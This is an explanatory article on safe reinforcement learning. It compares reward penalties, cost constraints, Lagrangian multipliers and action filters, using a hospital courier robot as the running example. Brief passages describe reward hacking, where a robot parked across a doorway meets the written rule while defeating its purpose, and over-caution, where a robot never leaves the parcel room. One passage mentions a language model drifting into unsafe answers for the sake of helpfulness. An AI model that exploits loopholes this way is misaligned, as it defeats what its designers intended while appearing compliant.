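# Penalties versus constraints for keeping reinforcement-learning agents away from unwanted actions

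## Two ways to tell an agent what not to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program receives a numerical score for the result of its actions, and training adjusts it so that high scores become more common. The score describes what the designer wants the program to do, but most real tasks also involve things it should not do. Designers have two standard ways to express these. They can subtract a penalty from the score each time the unwanted thing happens, or they can limit how much of it may happen and train the program to get the highest score within that limit.

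### A robot, its reward and its cost

A robot that carries parcels through hospital corridors must not hit anyone. The program that steers it is the *agent*. Once a second, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation that includes the robot's position, its speed and its distance from whatever its sensors detect. The agent then selects an *action*, such as braking or turning left. The rule that links states to actions is the *policy*. It is usually random, so in the same state the robot might brake nine times in ten and swerve the tenth. Training changes the policy but not the corridors, the people or the robot's motors.

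After each action the agent receives a *reward*, say 10 for a completed delivery and 0 otherwise. The total over one *episode*, here a ten-minute shift, is the *return*, and the agent is trained to raise its average return over many episodes. Most methods *discount* future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a delivery 100 seconds away counts for 37% of its full reward, and one 500 seconds away counts for less than 1%.

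A separate number, the *cost*, measures the unwanted behaviour. For example, the cost could be 1 for every second in which the robot moves within half a metre of a person, and 0 otherwise. Designers often discount cost as they discount reward, so a near miss late in the shift has little effect on training. Designers who care equally about every near miss have to add up the cost without a discount.

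Write J<sub>R</sub> for the average return of a policy and J<sub>C</sub> for its average total cost. The two methods then look like this:

| | Penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Training problem | maximise J<sub>R</sub> − w × J<sub>C</sub> | maximise J<sub>R</sub> subject to J<sub>C</sub> ≤ d |
| What the designer sets | the penalty weight w, in reward per unit of cost | the cost limit d, in units of cost |
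| What comes out of training | some amount of cost | some exchange rate between cost and reward |

The penalty weight sets how many seconds near a person a delivery is worth. If a designer picks w = 2, each second near a person subtracts 2 and each delivery adds 10, so a delivery is worth five close seconds. The robot gains from a short cut that adds one delivery and four close seconds, and loses from one that adds one delivery and six. The total number of close seconds also depends on how crowded the corridors are. The same weight might produce three per shift on a quiet ward and forty on a busy one. The weight's effect also depends on the size of the reward. If somebody raises the delivery reward to 100 and forgets to change w, a delivery becomes worth fifty close seconds.

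A cost limit of d = 5 describes the robot's behaviour, so a nurse with a stopwatch could check it. A penalty weight gives no stated level to compare the result with. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) put most weight on this difference in *Position*, which argues for constraints in deep learning generally. Raising a limit visibly changes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight also relaxes it but looks like routine tuning.

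They also tested how hard it is to reach a target level by adjusting a penalty weight. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. Of the runs that met the 70% minimum, the one closest to it reached 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for a method that aimed at 70% directly. A finer search might well have found a suitable weight, as the researchers concede, and a classifier is much simpler to train than a robot. But each attempt requires a full training run, and in another of their examples the search took seven runs.

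Even a large penalty may not keep an agent from an unwanted action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the example of a penalty of 100 for a collision and gives three reasons an agent may still collide: it expects the collision to lead to more than 100 in other rewards, the penalty is out of scale with the other rewards, or its estimate of future reward is poor in situations it has rarely met.

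Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty fits better than a constraint when the designer has a preference but no threshold. For example, the hospital may want the robot to be quiet without having a specific decibel limit in mind. For some problems, a well-chosen penalty weight w also leads to the same policy as a given constraint limit d.

### What a constraint can promise

Researchers use "constraint" to mean at least three things: a limit on average cost, a limit that holds in every state or every run, and a filter on single actions. Which one is used makes a real difference to the safety of people near the agent.

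**A limit on average cost** is the kind of constraint in the table above. It is formalized as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next; the constrained version adds a cost and a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, describes this formulation as one of the most popular, partly because cost has the same mathematical structure as return, so the same algorithms can estimate both.

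The constraint limits an average. A robot with five close seconds in every shift meets the limit d = 5, and so does a robot with none in 99 shifts and 500 in the hundredth. The limit also applies to the finished policy. According to Wachi and colleagues, most algorithms of this kind encourage safety during training and try to reach the required level by the end. The robot may spend its first thousand shifts well over the limit, which would be unacceptable on a ward, though harmless in a simulator.

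A tight limit on average cost can also limit how many episodes contain unwanted behavior. Suppose the cost is an undiscounted count of visits to some forbidden state. Any episode with a visit adds at least 1 to the count, so the probability of such an episode cannot exceed the average count per episode. A limit of 0.01 visits per episode therefore guarantees that at most one episode in a hundred contains a visit. However, an agent can break the limit even if it visits the state in fewer than one episode in a hundred. For example, an agent that makes 50 visits in one episode out of a thousand, and none in the rest, averages 0.05 visits per episode.

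**A limit in every state or every run** replaces the average with a requirement that, with probability 1, the cost of each step or the total cost of each episode does not exceed a threshold. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on totals can be converted into a limit on steps by tracking the remaining budget. With a budget of 5 and no discount, a robot that has used 3 may incur at most 2 in the next second, and once the budget is gone it may incur nothing until the shift ends. The return is usually lower because the policy has to give up every route that might occasionally exceed the threshold.

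Algorithms for step-by-step limits typically aim to guarantee safety during training as well as after it. This requires someone to supply knowledge beforehand, such as a model of how people move or a region in which the robot can safely begin, because an untrained robot cannot learn to avoid people by trial and error without running into someone.

Stating the stricter requirement also doesn't ensure that training meets it. One approach trains a second neural network to assign each state its own penalty weight. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this approach's instability to two causes. First, the network generalises too broadly and penalises safe states close to dangerous ones. Second, as the policy changes, the agent visits different states, and the network loses the correct penalties it had learned for states that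 are still dangerous. The paper proposes a more stable training procedure.

**A filter on single actions** works outside the learning algorithm. The policy proposes an action, and a separate module, often called a shield, checks it before it reaches the motors. In a game with a finite list of moves, the filter can be an *action mask*, which gives forbidden moves practically zero probability. For a robot that moves continuously, the filter may use what control engineers call a barrier function. Suppose the robot's clearance is its distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. The filter accepts an action only if the clearance one step later is at least, say, 80% of the clearance now. From a clearance of 1 metre the robot may go to 80 centimetres, then to 64, then to 51, so it slows as it approaches and its clearance never reaches zero. When an action fails the test, the filter substitutes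 the closest action that passes.

The filter is the only one of the three devices that works from the start of training, before the agent has learned anything. Its guarantee is only as reliable as its predictions and covers only what it tests for. If a visitor runs at the robot faster than it can reverse, no action passes the test, and a filter that measures clearance does nothing to stop a parcel from sliding off the tray.

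Filters also complicate learning, as Bista explains. Suppose the policy chooses to drive on, the filter makes the robot brake instead, and nobody gets hurt. If the learning algorithm records this outcome under "drive on", it learns that driving on was harmless, so it must record the action the robot carried out. Even then, the policy may come to depend on the filter. If a designer adds the filter only after training, the policy may never have learned to avoid people.

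### A penalty that sets its own weight

Most of the constrained training discussed in the literature uses the CMDP, and a common way to solve a CMDP is the *Lagrangian method*. It trains the agent on return minus a weighted cost, exactly as the penalty method does, but changes the weight as training goes on. The weight then goes by the name of *multiplier*. After each batch of episodes the algorithm measures the average cost and applies one line of arithmetic, given in this form in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of an open-source software library:

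new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step size × (measured cost − d))

Take the hospital robot with d = 5, a step size of 0.05 and a multiplier that starts at zero.

| Update | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | +20 | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9 | +4 | +0.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | −0.15 | 1.05 |

At the start, the multiplier is zero, so the robot gets no penalty for being close to people and spends 25 seconds per shift near them. The first update raises the multiplier to 1, a penalty of 1 for each close second. In the next batch of shifts, close time falls to 9 seconds per shift, which is still above the limit, so the multiplier rises again. At 1.20, the robot keeps well clear of people and spends only 2 seconds per shift near them. This is below the limit, so the multiplier falls a little and the robot can take up some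 of the deliveries it had been skipping. The "max(0, …)" matters when the robot stays below the limit for many updates. Without it, the multiplier could drop below zero, and the robot would then earn reward for getting close to people.

The Lagrangian method is a penalty method. Bista calls the multiplier, which is the penalty's weight, a learned price. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size is zero, so the weight never leaves its starting value. The constraint adds the number d, which the algorithm uses to determine whether to raise or lower the weight. At any point in training, the agent faces an ordinary penalty and can trade reward against it.

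This is why the method gives weak assurances during training. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) reports that it often violates the constraint in that period, since the current multiplier may make an unsafe policy worthwhile. The multiplier also reacts late. In the second row of the table, the cost had already dropped from 25 to 9, but the multiplier still rose because the update depends only on whether the cost is above the limit. The multiplier can therefore climb too high and make the robot overly cautious, then fall too far and let the violations return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering, where a controller that only accumulates past error tends to overshoot. They added a term for the size of the current excess and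 another for how fast the cost is changing, which reduced the swings.

The designer still has some tuning to do. According to the OmniSafe documentation, Lagrangian algorithms are sensitive to the starting multiplier and the step size, and the agent may earn little reward if either is too large or break the limit if they are too small. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic updating of the multiplier as standard practice with limited evidence behind it. The tuning does look easier than searching for a penalty weight, at least on simple problems. Ramirez and colleagues took the 20 values that had all failed as penalty weights in their classifier test and used them as step sizes, and 15 reached the 70% target. The other five were too small for the multiplier to grow in the time available. A multiplier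 that never stops growing often means that no policy can meet the limit.

### Why a penalty is not "shaping" in the strict sense

Papers on penalties often call them *reward shaping*, which has two meanings. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) mentions that some authors use the phrase for any change to the reward. In the stricter sense, it covers only extra rewards that speed up learning without changing the best policy.

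Extra rewards easily fail to do that. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of an agent that has to ride a bicycle to a goal and receives a bonus for keeping its balance. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles and collect the bonus for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

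γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) briefly derives why this is harmless. The bonus for the first step is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The bonus for the second step, discounted once, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). Adding the two cancels γΦ(s₁), and the terms for every later state except the last cancel in the same way. The total over T steps is γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s₀). The starting state does not depend on the policy, and the last term approaches zero in a long episode if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward is safe in this way, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. As restated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma,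 2026), the classical guarantee applies to a potential that stays fixed over time.

A penalty on unwanted actions, by contrast, is meant to change the agent's best policy. The hospital wants the robot's best policy to change from one that brushes past people to one that does not. Suppose the designer writes the penalty as a potential Φ, equal to −10 within half a metre of a person and 0 elsewhere, and ignores discounting. The robot loses 10 when it enters the zone and gets 10 back when it leaves. The total is zero on any route, so the robot brushes past people exactly as often as it would without the rule. A penalty works because the agent cannot earn it back, and for the same reason it can change the policy in ways nobody intended.

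Three questions help to judge how well a weight or a limit worked in a particular case. The first is how the designer arrived at the number, whether by calculation, by trial and error, or by copying it from earlier work. The second is whether the agent ended up unsafe or *over-cautious*, meaning that it avoided the unwanted action by giving up much of its task. For example, a robot that never leaves the parcel room is over-cautious, although it has a cost of zero and satisfies every limit in this section. The third is what the rule failed to cover. The cost defined above counts seconds in which the robot *moves* near a person, so a robot that parks across a doorway while people squeeze past also has a cost of zero. Behaviour that satisfies the written rule but defeats its purpose is a *loophole*, and researchers call exploiting one *reward hacking*.

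## When a penalty gives the same result as a constraint

A penalty gives the same result as a constraint if, at some penalty weight, the agent chooses the same policy it would choose under the constraint. Such a weight does not always exist. An example with only three policies shows why.

### A courier with three policies

Suppose the hospital's courier robot can follow one of three policies. *Fast* takes every shortcut, *careful* waits for people to pass, and *parked* stays in the parcel room. Cost is again the number of seconds the robot spends moving near a person. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each policy produces the same figures every day.

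| Policy | Reward per day | Cost per day | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Careful | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fast is the best policy at any weight w below 1, and parked is the best at any weight above 1. No weight selects careful, because it beats parked only when 3 − 4w is above 0, which requires w below 0.75, and it beats fast only when 3 − 4w is above 10 − 10w, which requires w above 1.17. A designer who tries one weight after another will see the robot switch from reckless to immobile at w = 1.

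Suppose the hospital replaces the penalty with a cost limit of 4 per day. The fast policy breaks the limit, the parked one earns nothing, and the careful one earns 3, so the careful policy is the best of the three.

If the limit applies to the average cost, however, the robot can do better by choosing at random each morning, with a 40% probability of fast and a 60% probability of parked. Its average reward is 0.4 × 10 = 4 and its average cost is also 4, so it meets the limit and gets 1 more reward than careful. In an ordinary Markov decision process, at least one of the best policies picks a definite action in each state, but a CMDP with a limit on average cost may need a randomised policy. The best policy may have to mix a rewarding, high-cost action with a safe, unrewarding one in the proportion that brings the average cost exactly to the limit.

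The hospital may not like this mixture, because on two days in five the robot spends 10 seconds close to people, two and a half times the limit, and on the other three days it delivers no parcels. If the hospital meant 4 seconds every day, it has to limit each day's total. The mixture then breaks the rule, and the careful policy becomes the right answer.

### Zero duality gap

Mixing policies also explains a well-known theorem that connects penalties with constraints. Take any weight w and find the policy with the highest penalised score, but refund w × d, the charge for the amount of cost that the limit allows:

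D(w) = the maximum, over all policies, of J<sub>R</sub> − w × (J<sub>C</sub> − d).

For a policy within the limit, the amount added back is at least as large as the penalty, so D(w) is never lower than the best return possible within the limit. The closest estimate penalties can give of that return is therefore the lowest value of D(w) over all weights. The difference between this estimate and the best return within the limit is the *duality gap*.

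For the courier with d = 4, D(w) is 10 − 6w for weights below 1, where fast is best, and 4w for weights above 1, where parked is best. Its minimum is D(1) = 4. The best mixture also earns 4, so the gap is zero. If the robot could not mix, its best return within the limit would be 3, and the gap would be 1.

In 2019 Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved that CMDPs in general have a duality gap of zero. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition), and that the agent can use any randomised policy. A neural network can represent only some of these policies, but Paternain and colleagues showed that the gap is still small if the network is flexible enough.

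The theorem holds even though return, as a function of a network's parameters, has many peaks and valleys. This is because return and cost are both weighted sums of the entries in a policy's *occupancy measure*, a table of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Blending the tables of two policies always gives the table of some policy, so any blend of two achievable combinations of return and cost is also achievable. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, rely on the same structure, which they call hidden convexity. They also point out that Slater's condition is stricter than necessary. For a limit on an ordinary total cost, it is enough that some policy meets the limit exactly. For example, if the courier's limit is zero, no policy has a cost below the limit, but parked has a cost of exactly zero, so the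 gap is still zero.

### The right weight produces a tie

When the gap is zero, the two problems have the same best value, but solving the penalised problem may still give a policy that breaks the limit. At the courier's "correct" weight, w = 1, fast and parked both score 0, and so does every mixture of them. Training on this score can therefore produce fast alone, which has a cost of 10, instead of the 40:60 mixture.

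*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) explains why tuning the penalty cannot single out the constrained solution when that solution is random. Once a penalty replaces the constraint, the agent faces an ordinary decision process, in which randomising is optimal only between actions of equal value. The penalty must therefore make the safe and unsafe actions equally good, so the agent loses nothing by always choosing the same one. In the paper's example, the best policy within the permitted risk takes an unsafe action with probability 0.1. This policy is optimal only when the penalty is exactly 10, and at that penalty every probability from 0 to 1 scores the same.

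The Lagrangian method has the same difficulty. As its multiplier moves around 1, the courier switches between fast and parked. The average over many rounds of training may be close to the limit, but the hospital has to install one policy, and the last one may be either fast or parked. Wolf and colleagues criticise earlier guarantees because a guarantee about the average over training gives a user little information about the final network, and because averaging the parameters of several networks does not generally produce a network that behaves like their average.

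Miguel Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2021, called *state augmentation*. They add the multiplier to the state, so that the policy learns what to do at each value of it, and they keep updating the multiplier after training has ended. For the courier, the policy learns to be fast when the multiplier is below 1 and to park when it is above. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of 0.7, five days look like this:

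| Day | Multiplier in the morning | Policy | Cost | Multiplier in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | fast | 10 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | parked | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | fast | 10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | parked | 0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | parked | 0 | 0.7 |

The cycle then repeats. The robot is fast on two days in five, so its average reward and average cost are both 4, and it has reached the right mixture without choosing at random. However, someone must keep measuring cost for as long as the robot works. The individual days are no safer than before, because the method limits only the average cost.

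### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues begin their argument for constraints with a problem much like the courier's. The task is to find the x between 0 and π/2 that minimizes cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. As x increases over this range, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the answer is the largest x that the limit allows. For ε = 0.6, this is about x = 0.644, where cos x is 0.8.

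The penalised version minimises cos x + c × sin x. For any positive weight c, the graph of this sum is a hump, so its lowest point is at one of the two ends. If c is below 1, the lowest point is x = π/2, which violates the limit. If c is above 1, it is x = 0, which satisfies the limit by more than necessary and makes cos x as large as possible. For ε = 0.6, calculus gives a "correct" multiplier of 0.75, but with c = 0.75 the desired x maximises the sum instead of minimising it.

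The plain Lagrangian method fails on this problem too, because x either oscillates or gets stuck at an end. Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer at every limit they tried, but only after they made the multiplier depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated one. Stooke and colleagues had already made this change, among others, for robots. It is mathematically equivalent to adding a squared penalty on violations.

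The example is consistent with the zero-gap theorem because the example does not allow x to be random. If x were π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, sin x would average 0.6, which is within the limit, and cos x would average 0.4, half of what the best single x achieves. So the objection is strongest when the designer wants one consistent behaviour, such as always being careful, and weaker when the agent may randomise.

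Their second argument is about the effort of tuning. In the classifier experiment described earlier, none of the 20 values hit the 70% target as a penalty weight, while 15 did as step sizes for the multiplier. In all 15 successful runs, the multiplier ended close to 1.83. The penalty search had skipped the weights near that value, going from 1, which gave 54%, to 2.15, which gave 75%. Many step sizes work because the step size affects how quickly training reaches the solution, whereas changing a penalty weight changes the solution itself.

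The example that took seven runs was a search for a penalty weight that would leave a small image classifier with half of its connections. Accuracy on the training data was above 99.9% in every run, so the wrong weights did little harm beyond wasting computing time. The Lagrangian method also gave the more accurate classifier, but this advantage may not carry over to other problems. It added about 5% to the time of a run in the first experiment and under 2% in the second, far less than the time an extra run would take. With several requirements, the designer must search for all the penalty weights together, as game developers have found.

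Their third argument, mentioned earlier, concerns accountability. A team may require a classifier to treat two groups equally, lower the penalty weight to gain some accuracy, and then report only the accuracy. Similarly, a language model that should never give unsafe answers may end up giving a few in return for being slightly more helpful, although nobody decided to allow that. But this is an argument for publishing a limit, and a team could train with a penalty, announce a limit and test the finished model against it. The advantage of a constraint is that the team must write down the limit before training begins.

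### When a penalty is the better choice

Ramirez and colleagues restrict their claim to non-negotiable requirements and discuss five objections to it. They fully accept the first, that a penalty is better suited to a preference, such as the hospital's wish for a quiet robot. They would also use penalties for terms that keep a model simple and for stand-in measurements with no known threshold. In these cases, a constraint would draw a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable where the problem has none. If the hospital would accept one more second at close range in exchange for an urgent delivery, a weight represents that preference better than a limit.

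Two other objections are practical. A penalty needs only one formula and the usual training software, while a constraint requires extra components that someone must choose and adjust. Penalties also often work well enough after moderate tuning, and a team may reasonably prefer a familiar method. Ramirez and colleagues reply that the Lagrangian method can use most of the same software, and that an acceptable compromise may still not meet the requirement.

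They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve. Training may oscillate or diverge because the multiplier follows noisy estimates of the cost from small samples. Damping helps but adds settings to tune. In their view this calls for better algorithms, since the penalised problem is just as noisy and the same difficulty arises in choosing the weight. This argument is less convincing for a team that has to deliver a working system with today's algorithms.

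The last objection is that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it in use. Ramirez and colleagues agree, but reply that penalties do not solve this problem either. They advise designers to build the requirement into the system where possible, so that the model cannot violate it, as an action mask prevents illegal moves in a game.

### Charging only for the excess

All the penalties described so far apply to every unit of cost, including cost within the limit. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude an older kind of penalty from their criticism, one that applies only to cost above the limit.

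With a daily limit of 4 seconds, such a penalty applies to 6 seconds under the fast policy and to none under the careful and parked policies. Their scores are 10 − 6w, 3 and 0. Any weight above 1.17, however large, makes careful the highest-scoring policy, which no weight on an ordinary penalty could do. Mathematicians call this an *exact penalty function* because, above some finite weight, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one.

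The same idea works for a limit on average cost. A mixture of fast and parked with average cost c earns an average reward of c. Above the limit of 4, its score is c − w × (c − 4), which falls as c rises if w is above 1. The mixture with an average cost of exactly 4 therefore scores best and no longer ties with the others.

Many algorithms square the excess because the exact penalty has a sharp corner at the limit, and training methods that follow slopes work better on smooth curves. The squared penalty is no longer exact, and the agent always ends slightly over the limit. The score c − w × (c − 4)² is highest at c = 4 + 1/(2w), which is 4.5 for a weight of 1 and 4.05 for a weight of 10. Halving the overshoot requires doubling the weight. Wolf and colleagues, who use a squared penalty, also find in their general analysis that the weight has to grow in inverse proportion to the violation the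 designer will tolerate.

To stay within a daily limit, the agent also needs to know how much cost it has already accumulated that day. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) add this running total to the state in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*. (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multiplier instead.) Their basic version penalizes an episode only if it exceeds the limit, and then for its entire cost. The courier's fast policy then scores 10 − 10w and the careful policy scores 3, so any weight w above 0.7 selects the careful policy.

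Jiang and colleagues also calculate weights that are certain to be large enough. To keep the probability of exceeding the limit at or below α, it is sufficient that

w ≥ (best return with no limit − best return if no episode may exceed the limit) / (α × limit).

For the courier and α = 10%, the formula gives a weight of (10 − 3) / (0.1 × 4) = 17.5. This is 25 times the weight the courier needs, because the formula has to hold for every problem with the same returns and limit. To use it, the designer also has to know two best returns before training has found either.

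### Penalties large enough to guarantee safety

If the limit is zero, even an ordinary penalty can match the constraint exactly. A courier that must never come close to anyone should park, and any weight above 1 makes parking the only optimal choice. Massiani and colleagues prove a general version for systems without randomness in which some states count as failures and end the episode. They call a state *viable* if the agent can still avoid failure forever. A car one metre from a wall at full speed has not crashed yet, but it is no longer viable. If the agent always fails within some maximum time after leaving the viable states, then some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe. These policies also earn the highest return possible for a safe policy, and both results hold for any larger penalty.

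The proof requires a risk limit of zero. Never failing is then equivalent to staying among the viable states, and within those states the agent faces an ordinary unconstrained problem. Massiani and colleagues stress that the result does not extend to a permitted risk above zero, where the ties return.

A bound in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) shows most clearly how large the penalty must be. They too assume that the environment is not random. Each reward is between r<sub>min</sub> and r<sub>max</sub>. After a disaster, the agent is stuck and loses C at every step forever. A fatal action is one after which disaster is unavoidable within H steps.

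The most an agent can hope for after a fatal action is H steps of the highest reward, followed by the endless loss. With discounting, this adds up to

[r<sub>max</sub> × (1 − γ<sup>H</sup>) − C × γ<sup>H</sup>] / (1 − γ).

The worst that can happen to an agent that stays safe is to receive the lowest reward for ever, which is worth r<sub>min</sub> / (1 − γ). The fatal action is never worth taking if the first amount is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

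C > (r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>min</sub>) / γ<sup>H</sup> − r<sub>max</sub>.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the thresholds are:

| Steps until disaster (H) | Smallest sufficient C per step | The same loss as a single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

The threshold grows exponentially with H because the agent discounts the disaster and collects rewards until it happens. A single penalty of 100, the textbook figure for a collision mentioned earlier, is certain to be enough only if the disaster always follows within 68 steps. Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth and conclude that if one bad event inevitably leads to another, the earlier one should be penalised.

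The bound assumes rewards that favor failure as strongly as possible, and many tasks need a much smaller penalty. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching the correct orbit, any failure penalty above zero made the satellite safe. When it also received reward for passing through roughly the right distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect reward on its way to a crash. When the designers instead subtracted reward for high speed and fuel use, the penalty had to be 136, because staying safe now reduced the satellite's total reward. The definition of failure was the same each time, so a designer who edits the reward should recalculate the penalty.

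In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a threshold penalty in environments that involve chance. Their tasks end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and they do not discount rewards. In one small example, every step carries a penalty of 1, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. If the penalty for the unsafe state is no larger than for an ordinary step, the best policy goes straight there, because the task then ends with a smaller total penalty. The agent prefers the goal only if the penalty for the unsafe state exceeds 2.

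Their general formula, the *Minmax penalty*, sets the reward in unsafe states just below

(r<sub>min</sub> − r<sub>max</sub>) × D / K,

or just below r<sub>min</sub> if that is lower. Here D is the *diameter*, the longest time that the agent can expect to take before the task ends. K, the *controllability*, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. With rewards between −1 and 0, a diameter of 20 and full control (K = 1), the reward in an unsafe state must be below −20. If chance decides most outcomes and K is 0.1, it must be below −200, since a safer choice then reduces the risk only slightly and the agent needs a stronger reason to make it.

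However, the formula gives no answer when two different policies are equally safe, because K, defined as the smallest difference in safety between any two policies, is then zero. The algorithm that Nangue Tasse and colleagues use does not calculate K. It sets the penalty to the difference between the lowest and highest values that the agent has so far estimated for any state. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Under two constrained methods with a cost limit of zero, the robot still collided often. With the learned penalty, it collided far less, but it earned a lower return and took long detours. The test suited the penalty because all collisions were equally forbidden and each one ended the episode.

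All these guarantees apply to the best possible policy, which training may not find. Massiani and colleagues say it is an open question whether a finite penalty still ensures safety when a neural network only approximates the value of each state. They also expect penalties to distort behaviour when no policy is guaranteed to avoid failure, such as on a crowded hospital ward.

### What an oversized penalty costs

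Even where larger penalties preserve the guarantee, an enormous one makes learning slower in practice. Wolf and colleagues trained an agent to explore a grid as evenly as possible within a safety limit, using a squared penalty on the excess. When they raised the weight from 0.005 to 100, training time rose from about 2,200 rounds to about 10,000. Once the weight was large enough to enforce the limit, further increases hardly changed the final behaviour. In their theory, learning slows because a large weight makes the score drop steeply just beyond the limit. The algorithm then has to take smaller steps to avoid overshooting, and it needs more sampled episodes to estimate each step accurately.

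This is a small drawback. In the last 1,000 rounds, the penalised agent was within a small tolerance of the limit 97% of the time, compared with 65% for an agent using a Lagrangian method on the same grid. The comparison is weak evidence about ordinary penalties, because this one applied only to violations and its designers had to state a limit.

An oversized weight can also distort what the agent learns. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) warn in *CSPO* that large weights in exact penalties can amplify errors in the estimated direction of improvement. Suppose the courier's true cost is 4, but a small sample of days puts it at 5. That error changes the score by 2 at a weight of 2, but by 151 at a weight of 151, which is about 15 times what the fast policy earns in a day. At the larger weight, the sampling error mostly determines the next update. They also report that badly tuned penalties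 produce agents that are either over-cautious or keep breaking the limit. Their algorithm combines a multiplier with a penalty on the excess, and makes a weaker correction where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost. Experiments with simulated robots have shown that multipliers can be unstable too.

Massiani and colleagues caution that a huge penalty can also stop the agent from exploring. A robot that has not yet learned to steer will come too close to people on most of its trips. If each second spent too close carries a penalty of 151, the robot soon learns to stay in the parcel room, and it stops gathering the experience it needs to learn to keep its distance from people. Thomas and colleagues saw a milder version of this in simulation when they set C by hand. Higher values led to fewer accidents but slower progress on the task.

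Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough, although designers can rarely calculate it. Jiang and colleagues approach it by starting with a large weight and reducing it by 5% whenever the highest total cost in recent episodes is within the limit, down to a fixed minimum. Like a Lagrangian multiplier, this weight depends on measured cost and a stated limit, but it can only decrease.

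## Illegal moves in a strategy game

A penalty that is too large can teach an agent to avoid its task along with the forbidden action. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, measured this effect in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game built for research. They trained some agents with a penalty for illegal commands and others with an action mask, which filters such commands out. μRTS discards illegal commands before they can do any damage, so the experiment compares the methods' effects on learning rather than on safety.

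### Why most commands are illegal

The agent controls a base and a worker in one corner of a square map. It earns a reward of 1 when the worker harvests a resource and another 1 when the worker returns it to the base. A game lasts at most 200 steps.

Each command has eight parts. The first is the square of the unit that should act, and the second is the type of action: do nothing, move, harvest, return, produce or attack. The other six give directions, the kind of unit to produce and the square to attack. The first part can be any square on the map, but usually only two squares hold a unit that the agent can command. A randomly chosen square is therefore valid with probability 2/16 on a 4×4 map and 2/576 on a 24×24 map.

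A harvest also needs the right type of action and the right direction. If the worker stands beside a single resource, a random command has a 1 in 384 (16 × 6 × 4) chance of harvesting it on the small map and a 1 in 13,824 chance on the large one. At 200 steps per game, that is about one harvest every two games on the small map and one every 69 games on the large one.

### How an action mask works

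The agent's neural network gives every action a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, each proportional to e<sup>score</sup>. Huang and Ontañón illustrate the mask with four actions, each with a score of 1. The third action is illegal. Suppose the agent chooses action 1 and receives a reward of 1. The training algorithm uses the *gradient* to determine in which direction, and how strongly, to change each score.

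| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (illegal) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Score with mask | 1 | 1 | −100,000,000 | 1 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

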